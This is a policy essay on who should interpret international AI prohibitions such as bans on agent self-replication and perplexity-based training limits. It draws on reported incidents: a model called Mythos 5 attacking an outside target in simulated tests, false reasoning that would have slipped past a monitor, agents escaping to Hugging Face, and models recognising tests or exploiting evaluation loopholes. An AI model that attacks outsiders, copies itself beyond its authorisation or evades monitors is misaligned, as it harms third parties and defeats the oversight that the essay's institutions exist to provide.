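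The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. If momentum is the main cause, developers could make models check their authorisation afresh whenever they condense their notes. If the model's reasoning favours whatever conclusion lets it finish the task, a fresh check may produce another bad argument, and developers would have to change the training. AISI's experiments are some evidence against a remedy that relies on notes alone, because the attacks continued even after the researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from the notes.

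Both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared, and that newer models behaved much better. In AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 per cent of runs. Anthropic's Opus 5 did so in 1 per cent and Opus 5.5 in none. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra reached 32 per cent, though it usually stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated.

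Anthropic and AISI disagree about why Anthropic's newer models improved. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. AISI will not confidently attribute the improvement to training, because the newer models more often suspected that they were being tested on whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2 per cent of runs.

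A regulator deciding whether to let a newer model take a risky test would need to know which explanation is right. If only Anthropic had published, the regulator might have taken the falling numbers as proof that the training had worked. AISI's analysis gives it a reason to hesitate. This is the strongest evidence here for the pluralist argument, because AISI publicly identified a possible error in a reassuring account. Its analysis did not settle which explanation is right, and no decision rule determines which analysis a regulator should act on.

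The two bodies' agreement deserves less weight than their disagreement. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that Anthropic performed its analysis independently. But Järviniemi and colleagues write that the two groups worked closely together, sharing and discussing their findings, and that researchers at both could read the same transcripts. AISI also used Anthropic's Opus 5 to help run its simulations and to classify all the responses. If Opus 5 overlooks some kind of misbehaviour in other Claude models, AISI's figures may omit it too.

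Much of the evidence also came from the models' own written reasoning, which AISI acknowledges it cannot easily verify. A monitor that relies on such reasoning can repeat the model's mistakes. In an earlier incident, Anthropic had found that one of its monitoring systems would probably not have flagged an attack by Mythos 5, because the model's false reasoning made the attack look legitimate.

The two bodies did have different reasons for embarrassment, which makes their judgments somewhat independent even when the evidence is the same. Anthropic had built the model, while AISI had given it access to the open internet, and XenoSpectrum reports that faulty instructions in some of the exercises prohibited the intended route to the solution. The incident also illustrates Sagan's common failure, because a test meant as a safeguard gave the model the opportunity to attack a stranger. AISI has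 since stopped giving models internet access by default in these exercises.

### How independent the evaluators are

AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced models, for a further review. METR's involvement had already helped uncover a mistake in a different investigation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found only three of the four cases in which Claude models had entered outside systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth case, from January.

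Anthropic found the error itself because METR was going to read the files, which is the opposite of the shirking that worried Sagan. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. However, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an automatic filter had picked out, so the search could have missed cases that fall in a blind spot common to Anthropic's models.

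Anthropic set out more lasting terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Six METR staff have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. The company cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently within agreed scopes, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

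These are considerable freedoms by the standards of outside testing, but the comparison with bank examiners is too generous. A bank examiner works for a public authority and the bank cannot send the examiner away, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have them. As the companies describe them, the agreements cover access and publication, and give the evaluators no power to forbid anything. The evaluators therefore don't count among the five voting bodies in the decision-rule calculations. They can still make the voters' errors rarer if their reports arrive before the decision and the redactions leave out nothing that matters. A delay of a few weeks could make a report useless to a regulator that has to rule on a test next Monday.

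METR now has access to both companies. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, into the escape of OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. This access gives METR an unusual chance to notice the same fault in two laboratories. But if METR misunderstands how an agent might hide a copy of itself, the misunderstanding may affect the evidence from both companies. If regulators in five countries all relied on METR's reports, they would be little more likely to catch that mistake than a single regulator.

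OpenAI's use of four organisations reduces this danger only if their scopes overlap. If one looks for deception and another studies the model's internal workings, only one organisation examines each question. That divides the work sensibly, but none of the four can then catch the others' mistakes.

In the case of the copying agent, the regulator and the treaty body would gain more from a second recording device on the building's network cable, one that the company could not alter, than from a third opinion on the company's own logs.

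## What can be learned by experiment when a mistake cannot be undone

Pluralists hope to learn how each reading of a prohibition works in practice, which is more than a recording device can establish from one test. Sabel and Zeitlin's method is an elaborate version of a simple procedure, in which countries adopt different readings, compare the results and drop the reading that did worse. American lawyers often trace the idea to Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in a 1932 case, in which the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to make and sell ice. Brandeis wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

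With ice, Brandeis could take that condition for granted. Legal experiments also need visible results and time to correct a mistake.

Rules on hiring software meet these conditions fairly well. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes two American approaches. New York City forbids employers to use automated hiring tools without a recent independent audit for bias, while Colorado chose a general duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid discrimination. Researchers could compare whom employers hire in each place. If the audits caught very little, the city could change its law, and its mistake would not have harmed applicants in Denver. The paper also observes that a distinct new rule complicates the law but can improve on existing rules, while a copied rule keeps the law simpler but entrenches the existing approach.

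Replication tests are different, because an agent that escapes in one country can reach all the others.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a country adopts the permissive reading of a replication ban. There is an even chance that this reading is completely safe; otherwise, it carries a 2 per cent chance each year of a global, irreversible loss. Ten years pass and nothing goes wrong.

If the reading is safe, ten clean years were certain. If it is dangerous, their probability was 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the probability that the reading is dangerous after all:

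(0.5 × 0.82) ÷ (0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.41 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 0.45

A decade without an accident has lowered it only from 50 per cent to about 45.

More countries would supply evidence faster. If ten of them applied the permissive reading for five years, and a dangerous reading gave each its own 2 per cent yearly chance of causing the loss, the probability of fifty jurisdiction-years without a loss under that reading would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. After fifty such years, the same formula would put the probability that the reading is dangerous at 0.18 ÷ 0.68, or about 27 per cent. But if the reading is dangerous, the experiment would have a 64 per cent chance of causing the loss. Allowing for the 50 per cent chance that the reading is safe, the countries would run a 32 per cent risk of catastrophe for evidence that would be only moderately reassuring.

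| Clean jurisdiction-years | Probability that the reading is dangerous | Chance of the loss along the way, if it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 10 | 45% | 18% |
| 50 | 27% | 64% |
| 100 | 12% | 87% |
| 150 | 5% | 95% |

The figures are invented, but better ones would not remove the problem. A record without the loss multiplies the odds of danger by the chance of surviving the experiment under a dangerous reading. Lowering the probability of danger from 50 to 10 per cent therefore requires countries to accept an 89 per cent chance of the loss if the reading is dangerous, whatever the yearly rate. At 0.2 per cent a year instead of 2, the countries would face less risk each year but need about ten times as many years to learn the same amount.

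The arithmetic is the same for a loss that stays in one country, but the outcome is much better. Suppose the permissive reading might permanently wreck the payment system of any country that adopts it. If it is dangerous, there is again a 64 per cent chance that at least one of the ten countries suffers the loss within five years, but the others see what happened and drop the reading. When the loss is global, strict countries suffer it too, so they cannot serve as a comparison. Their record matches that of the permissive countries until the catastrophe, and after that it is too late for anyone to use the difference between the two readings.

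A real clean record would be even weaker evidence than the table suggests, because the calculation treats every year as a repetition of the same trial. Ten years without an incident among agents that could barely operate a second machine would provide little evidence about agents that can find and rent one.

### Keeping the choice open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a general argument for caution in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered a planner deciding whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it undeveloped. The planner can develop the land later but cannot restore it once it is developed. Arrow and Fisher showed that even a planner who is indifferent to risk should count the loss of the option to preserve the land as a reason against developing it now.

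For example, suppose that clearing a forest will turn out to be worth either 30 more than keeping it or 20 less, with equal probability. Clearing it today is worth 5 on average. If a year's study would reveal the answer and the delay loses 3, waiting is worth 0.5 × 30 − 3, or 12, because the planner will clear the forest only if that proves to be the better choice. Arrow and Fisher did not conclude that irreversible steps are always wrong. If the delay lost more than 10, the planner should clear the forest at once.

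A planner who leaves a forest standing while studying whether to clear it can still clear it later. Similarly, states that read a replication ban strictly can relax that reading later. But waiting helps only if the planner learns something from the study. If running replication tests were the only way to learn whether they are safe, a ban would postpone the decision without improving it. Whether caution is worthwhile therefore depends on finding other sources of evidence.

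Strict readings can also cause lasting losses. Patients may die waiting for a delayed medicine, and smaller companies may go out of business if only the largest can afford to comply. Relaxing the rule five years later will not bring those companies back, and by then the surviving company will have the money and a motive to lobby against the change.

The weight these losses deserve depends mostly on the probability of catastrophe. In the example, the permissive reading has a one-in-two chance of being dangerous and, if it is, a 2 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe in each year that one country uses it. The overall risk is therefore 1 per cent a year. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people alive, that would be an expected 80 million deaths a year. About 60 million people now die each year from all causes, so no medicine could justify the risk. But if the chance that the reading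 is dangerous were one in 10,000, the expected toll would be 16,000 deaths a year, and one good drug might save more people than that. Two officials who agree completely about the value of life can thus disagree about a test because they start from different probabilities, and they cannot safely run the experiment that would settle their disagreement.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a similar predicament as an "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. International coordination makes the first danger worse, because countries that all adopt one rule cannot compare it with another. Without coordination, though, the most permissive country exposes everybody else to harm. The constitutionalist's single early reading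 involves a real loss, because it reduces legal experimentation even where experiments would have been harmless.

### What countries can still vary

States can recover much of that loss by agreeing on the most permissive reading that any of them may adopt, and trying only stricter ones. Suppose they all forbid replication tests on any network connected to the internet. One country might also require an engineer to approve every copy. A second might make the company pay an outside team to spend a month trying to break out of the network before the test begins. A third could set a lower threshold for the models that need a licence. If the outside team keeps finding leaks that the company's own engineers missed, the other countries have a reason to require one too.

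Reporting duties are also worth comparing. One regulator could require a report within 24 hours of any unapproved copy, and another could require a monthly summary. After a year or two, they could see which duty produced reports early enough to act on. The number of incidents would be a poor measure by itself, since a country that looks harder will find more.

It would be unsafe to let one country waive the sealed network, exempt a popular kind of agent, or accept a developer's word in place of evidence. Countries can safely vary standards of evidence only by making them stricter. A country could safely experiment with requiring both a sealed network and an independent attempt to break out of it, but requiring neither is the dangerous experiment in the table.

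Countries can learn from near misses some of what they cannot safely learn from catastrophes. Suppose a dangerous reading has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Suppose it also produces a near miss, such as a copy that reaches an outside machine but fails to start, in one out of five years that pass without a catastrophe, and a safe reading never does. The chance that a year under the dangerous reading brings neither is 0.98 × 0.8, or about 0.78. Ten such years would lower the probability that the reading is dangerous from 50 per cent to about 8 per cent, compared with 45 per cent if the country counted only catastrophes. If the country also stopped at the first near miss, its chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years under a dangerous reading would fall from 18 per cent to about 8 per cent.

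An 8 per cent chance of catastrophe is still far too high, so near misses do not make the permissive experiment acceptable. Near misses are more useful under rules that are already strict, where they can show that even the common minimum is too lax. They help only if someone notices and reports them. American pilots have reported close calls confidentially to NASA since 1976, partly because the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations when they do. AI companies have less reason to be so open, and even a willing company can miss its own incidents. Anthropic, for example, did not find a case from January until August.

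Simulations allow experiments that no regulator would permit with real targets. AISI's replay of Mythos 5's attack, for example, put no real maintainer at risk. Regulators could also use simulations to test legal readings. They could give groups of identical agents different instructions about what counts as authorisation, and record how often each group copies itself in a simulated network. But a simulation is informative only if the agent behaves in it as it would elsewhere, and models often recognise tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models also exploit loopholes in evaluations more often than before, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter most for automating AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

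### A limit that has to change

The common minimum cannot stay fixed either. The public argument between OpenAI and Anthropic in November and December 2026 over a proposed limit on AI development shows how quickly a precise interpretation can go out of date.

The proposal concerned pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The loss equals the logarithm of another measure, perplexity, and is therefore also called log-perplexity. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69.

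In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reported the company's own measurements and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage. Pachocki expected new transformative capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, though he did not know what they would be. He also expected models at that level to recognise tests more often and today's main auditing methods to work less well. He therefore proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published eight days later,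 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that under their proposal companies would need safeguards in place before each step up.

Even a numerical limit would need an interpreter. Davidmanheim pointed out on the day Pachocki published that the same number does not mean the same thing at every company. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.70, but if the other divides it into 1,250, its loss per token is 0.56. A limit that stopped models below 0.68 without adjusting for this difference would stop only the second. OpenAI staff answered that they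 had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They are probably right about the adjustment, but somebody has to decide on it, and every company would prefer the version that favors its own models.

Companies could also manipulate a model's measured perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would catch this at once. But if a company trained its models to predict several tokens at a time, an honest auditor might be unable to tell whether it was evading the limit or just doing better research. A numerical limit can therefore lead to the same kind of dispute as the word "authorisation".

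Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but found three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. One was that companies could easily game it. Another was that loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model is rewarded for doing tasks well. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

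Kaplan's remaining objection was that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where he thinks the risk of models acting against human intentions may be greater. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A country that tightened the perplexity limit on its own would not necessarily be running a safe experiment, because companies might respond by doing more reinforcement learning. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic also warned that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

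If regulators had set a limit slightly below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023, they would probably have let through most of what OpenAI built until late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved 52 per cent as fast as the best open models. If that also held for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, two years under a perplexity limit would produce roughly as much progress as one year without it.

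Thresholds based on computing power become outdated for the same reason. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above that figure, a rule that would now miss most of the new models from one of the leading developers.

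Regulators also have to decide how often to revise a limit, and the pace of progress can change before they notice. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If a limit were set 0.05 below the log-perplexity of the best current model, developers would have taken more than two years to reach it at the old pace but would need less than four months at the new one. A treaty body that reviewed the limit every two years would then be far too late.

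The faster pace may not last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had struggled with pretraining for two years, fixed its problems, and then benefited from two years of ordinary research all at once. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the faster pace is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on a small amount of text. But even if gw is right, a treaty with a fixed review schedule would have failed, because the sudden improvement would have carried models past the limit between reviews. It would be safer to tie reviews to events, such as a fall in loss of 0.02 since the last review, than to dates alone.

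Each revision is also an opportunity to loosen the rule. Arrow and Fisher's argument suggests that an interpreter should be able to tighten a limit at once but have to produce new evidence before relaxing it. Even then, relaxing it may be dangerous. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would go on discovering better training methods that the limit kept them from using. When the limit rose, or when one company broke it, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without the limit. They think the delay is still worthwhile unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time does good.

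The argument between the two companies was a safe legal experiment. In less than two weeks, several people applied one proposed reading to existing models and found where it failed, without anyone having to train a more dangerous model. Regulators could test every proposed limit this way, including the additions Kaplan suggests: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. They would check which past models each measure would have stopped, and whether those were the models that later caused trouble. Nobody had a reason to game the perplexity of GPT-4o, so these tests would not show how companies will behave once a limit binds them.

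Somebody has to watch for evasion and amend the rule. Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit despite its faults, provided a reasonable third party adjudicates it. Pachocki did not name an adjudicator.

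## Who would accept a single interpreter, and who would control it

Whoever adjudicated a limit like Pachocki's would rule on some of the world's most valuable companies and on the governments that host them. Those companies and governments would obey more readily if they controlled the adjudicator, but everyone else would then have less reason to trust it.

### What powerful states prefer

Krisch fears that a single framework would entrench whoever was strongest when it began. By contrast, Benvenisti and Downs (2007) argue in *The Empire's New Clothes* that powerful states work to keep international law fragmented. Open hierarchy now looks illegitimate, they say, and a fragmented system lets these states stay dominant while answering to fewer people at home and abroad.

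In their account, narrow institutions stop weaker states from building coalitions across subjects. Kenya, for instance, helped found both the international network of AI safety institutes and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in July 2026 to spread access to AI. Kenya might gladly support a strict ban on self-replication in return for computing power, but it would struggle to make that trade in either body, because the first deals with safety and the second mainly with access. Overlapping mandates also make it hard for anyone to reunite the divided institutions. And because the disorder looks accidental, powerful states escape blame for a system they did most to create. If the copying agent escaped while the regulator and the treaty body were still arguing, the governments that had left the decision rule out of the treaty could blame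 the fragmented system.

The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti later saw the same "divide and conquer" strategy in trade talks between the United States and the EU, and in separate talks among Pacific countries. The negotiators worked in secret, which excluded many of the people the new rules would affect.

AI institutions already divide along similar lines. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared fifteen AI governance bodies and agreements. None of the eight Western and like-minded ones put development at the centre of its agenda, while six of the other seven did. That fits the argument about cross-subject coalitions but does not show that anyone planned the division.

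The history of intellectual property rules supports both theories. Cihon and colleagues recount how rich countries resisted a UN trade and development body's efforts to address the subject and moved it to the World Intellectual Property Organization, then to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries. Benvenisti and Downs would expect these moves between forums. But the rich countries ended up with strict rules inside one strong organisation, which is what Krisch fears.

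The two theories may describe the same states at different times. In *Comment on Nico Krisch, “The Decay of Consent”*, a reply to one of Krisch's later articles, Benvenisti and Downs suggest that a declining hegemon will embrace formal institutions to preserve its power for as long as it can. If so, a leading state would prefer many forums while it expected to stay ahead, and one framework once it expected others to catch up. Washington's attitude to an AI court would then depend on how long it expected the American lead to last.

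To decide between the theories, researchers would need to know what powerful states do when offered a single body in which they have a veto. If they refuse it even with a veto, Benvenisti and Downs have the better explanation. If they accept it and then try to close the alternatives, Krisch has the better one. Researchers could also compare how often weaker states got what they asked for when one forum handled a subject and when several did. The best-known cases conflict, since opponents of landmines won a treaty by changing forums, while developing countries lost on intellectual property when others changed forums. For now, the evidence supports a more limited conclusion, that powerful states benefit from any arrangement they can leave without losing much. A final interpreter would restrain them only if leaving meant losing something they wanted.

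### What it costs to capture an interpreter

Companies as well as states have power over AI. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, reviews a long book in which the legal scholar Matthijs Maas finds some promise in a fragmented system. Chesterman complains that Maas says what "we" should do, using the word more than 400 times, without explaining why the people with power would do it. A few companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Governments still control markets, infrastructure and important supplies, but may have little incentive to use that control for a common purpose.

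Cihon and colleagues warn that a central body gives lobbyists a single place to apply pressure, and cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. The number of bodies matters less than the decision rule. Suppose a company can capture any one interpreter by spending $10 million on lobbying, jobs for its former officials and favorable research. Permission for a dangerous test then costs $10 million if there is one final interpreter. With five interpreters, it still costs $10 million if one approval is enough, and the company can choose the weakest. It costs $50 million only if all five must approve, but then a rival that wants to stop a harmless test needs to capture only one.

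A treaty can make an interpreter harder to influence by controlling who funds it. According to Magliveras (2026), WAICO's founding agreement lets the organisation take money from companies and individuals if its council approves and the money does not distort its purposes. That may be reasonable for a body that runs training courses. An interpreter of red lines should not take any money from the companies it judges, because it would be hard to show afterwards that a contribution had changed a ruling.

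### Which states would join

In 2020, Cihon and colleagues thought that one central AI body would be better for participation than many separate ones. Every extra forum means more travel, more reports and another secretariat competing for the same few machine-learning experts. Poorer governments and civil society groups drop out first. Having many forums has not ensured wide participation. For example, Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven countries, the members of the G7, belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred others belonged to none.

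Speed and ambition were arguments against the central body. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. At that pace, an AI treaty whose negotiations began in 2027 would not take effect until 2038. Negotiations also take longer as membership grows. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent, whereas 125 parties later took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. Cihon and colleagues expected AI talks to be especially slow, because a few states have far more at stake than the rest and private companies know more than governments do.

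Cihon and colleagues also concluded that a central AI body would probably have to either limit its membership or weaken its rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, for example, weakened its legal duties so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. A bad central body could be worse than none, since an institution that survives without achieving anything may block better attempts.

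A treaty with a single interpreter might still attract many members if it offered them something in return. Gilligan (2004) notes that the founders of the International Monetary Fund wanted as many members as possible, and the Fund opened in 1946 with 39 countries, about 89 per cent of the world's market economies. The Fund could ask members to accept obligations because it could also lend them money. An AI treaty might similarly offer computing power, training or access to advanced models to countries that accepted its interpreter.

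Cihon and colleagues recommended watching whether the existing institutions would organise themselves, and the signs since then are not encouraging. Guey and colleagues summarise a 2025 study in which Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg catalogued more than a hundred institutions in what they call the AI regime complex and found no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labour. Several bodies doing similar work could still check one another, but optimists had hoped they would specialise in an orderly way.

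WAICO has since shown that a new organisation can form quickly. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement a year later (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial*, 2026). By November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026), which needs only three ratifications to take effect.

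WAICO grew fast partly because it requires little of its members. Any state may apply, whatever its political values. Guey and colleagues scored each institution by adding its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO's proposed design scored +2, the UN's new AI bodies 0 and the EU's AI Act −2. The scale is crude because it treats safety and development as opposites, although a ban on runaway AI would serve countries at both ends. But it shows that WAICO attracted its members in a different way from the Western bodies, most of which have fewer members and stricter commitments.

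Before the signing, Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO would attract mostly developing countries and overlap little with the Global Partnership on AI, a group built on shared democratic values. The membership list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* matches these predictions. Of the 37 members in August, 16 were in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Neither the United States nor any EU country had joined. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are among the few countries that belong to both groups.

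WAICO is not yet a rival interpreter of red lines. It covers only civilian AI, and it has a council and a secretariat but no court. Guey and colleagues think it most resembles a caucus, where developing countries could agree on a position to take to other forums. But Magliveras notes that its functions include coordinating governance rules and technical standards, and that it could issue binding principles without a new treaty. If its council can't reach consensus, it decides by a two-thirds majority of the members voting, provided two-thirds of all members attend. Once all 38 have ratified, 18 votes could be enough. Those 18 members could adopt a testing standard that treated the copying agent's first copy as routine, and a laboratory in any member country could cite that standard.

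WAICO also weakens the incentives other bodies can offer. A government that can get training and technology from WAICO without accepting any prohibition has less reason to accept one elsewhere in exchange for the same things. China could reduce this problem by making some of WAICO's benefits conditional on obeying a replication ban, but that would make membership much less attractive.

All this weakens the pluralist claim that states accept a prohibition more widely when several bodies interpret it. States may accept such a prohibition because each expects to follow the reading it already prefers. A better measure of acceptance is how many states stop a test they wanted to run after someone else's interpreter rules against it. By that measure, a treaty with 20 members would have more acceptance than one with 150 if only the smaller group obeyed unwelcome rulings.

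Chesterman suggests another reason to doubt that states will agree to a single interpreter soon. Major changes in international institutions usually follow a crisis, as the League of Nations followed the First World War and the UN the Second. States sometimes act earlier, as they did with the Montreal Protocol. But if they accepted a single interpreter only after a global, irreversible harm, it would be too late to help prevent that harm.

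### A council of two

A council started by just the United States and China, as in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, avoids many of these obstacles. Two governments can negotiate faster than 125, and they can accept strict rules without weakening them for reluctant members. Together they also have authority over most of the leading developers. Cihon and colleagues mention a similar "critical mass" approach, in which the states that matter most start and others follow.

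Each government would join because its veto protected it from the other, but the vetoes would not protect anyone else when the two agreed. Both would benefit from a reading of "authorisation" that let their companies test ever stronger agents, and if they agreed on that reading, there would be no third member to object. The interpreter would be captured without bribery or lobbying, because its members would be the two governments with the most to gain from a permissive reading.

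The council's early coverage would not last either. The draft treaty's estimate is that the computation needed for a given AI ability falls by two-thirds each year, or a hundredfold in a little over four years. Companies in Brazil, France or the Gulf could then afford work that at first only American and Chinese companies could. The council would need cooperation from countries that had spent four years obeying, or ignoring, rules they had no part in making. The two founders could use their control over chips to enforce the rules, but that would become harder as fewer chips were needed.

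China's membership in both the council and WAICO could help the council by bringing in WAICO's other members, perhaps through a shared seat. The United States would probably regard that seat as a second Chinese vote unless the other members chose their representative without China. Double membership could also hurt the council. If the council blocked China in a dispute, China could take the dispute to WAICO, where the United States would have no vote, and ask a friendlier majority for a milder standard.

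### Whose consent counts

When a country's regulator adopts an interpretation of a prohibition on global catastrophe, it affects people far beyond that country. Krisch holds that any community claiming authority must explain how it takes seriously both outsiders' claim to be included and insiders' claim to pursue their own goals through their own institutions. Otherwise, it cannot present its decision as self-government.

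He thinks a claim can sometimes stand even if it leaves outsiders out. For example, he gives some weight to European resistance to genetically modified crops because it had deep roots in popular feeling and democratic practice. But the European reading was mostly strict, and the outsiders it harmed were farmers who lost sales. A permissive reading of a replication ban might lead to outsiders' deaths.

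Suppose a country of 400 million people, a twentieth of humanity, considers a test with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The expected toll is 8,000 deaths, 400 at home and 7,600 abroad. A regulator that counted only its own citizens would approve the test if it expected to save more than 400 of them, for instance by speeding up medical research. That threshold would be twenty times too low for the world as a whole, even if the regulator made no factual mistake.

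The regulator could reply that its network is sealed, so outsiders face no risk. That would satisfy Krisch's test if it were true and outsiders could check it, so the regulator would have to admit foreign inspectors. The regulator could also argue that outsiders benefit, because its own test may expose a dangerous model before release. This is a serious argument, but it supports asking outsiders for approval, because their representatives have reason to give it if the regulator's test is as good for them as the regulator believes.

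A harder objection is that nearly every national decision puts foreigners at some risk. Countries license chemical plants near borders and run laboratories that study dangerous viruses, and no government could function if each affected foreigner had a veto. This is a good argument against requiring outsiders to consent to every risk, but it fails here because the harm is of a different kind. When a chemical plant poisons a river, the neighbouring country can demand compensation and restrict the trade that paid for the plant. After a global, irreversible catastrophe, outsiders can do neither, so their only effective protection comes before the decision. A permissive national reading therefore fails Krisch's test if it gives them no protection at that stage.

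One country's strict reading of a prohibition passes more easily, though not automatically. People in other countries may lose a medicine that the forbidden research would have produced, but they can usually try to develop it themselves, unless only one country has a capable laboratory.

A council of the United States and China would do somewhat better than one country. The two have about 1.75 billion people, or 22 per cent of humanity, so if the council counted only its own citizens, it would set the threshold about four and a half times too low, compared with twenty times for one country. Each government would also have to persuade the other, but 78 per cent of the people at risk would still be unrepresented.

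The council looks uncomfortably similar to Krisch's examples of bodies that deserve little respect. The OECD negotiated investment rules aimed mainly at non-members, the Basel Committee wrote financial regulations for the rest of the world, and the Financial Action Task Force enforced money-laundering standards on countries outside it. Krisch allows exclusion if there is a compelling justification, and the council would have one at first, because the danger is urgent and the council's two members host most of the companies that create it. That justification is stronger for prohibitions that bind those companies than for permissions that expose everyone else to the danger. It also weakens if the council forbids other countries to train models while making exceptions for American and Chinese laboratories.

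At WAICO's launch, António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO meets that standard better than a council of two, but it too leaves out most of the world's states.

Formal consent alone would not protect the outsiders. Benvenisti and Downs doubt that it ever restrained powerful states much. They cite the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who compared most states' consent to treaties with clicking "I Agree" on a software company's terms, because those states cannot realistically stay out. Benvenisti and Downs put more hope in procedures that let outsiders speak and oblige the powerful to give reasons. They think even procedures that exist mainly to legitimise power bring in interests that the powerful would otherwise have disregarded.

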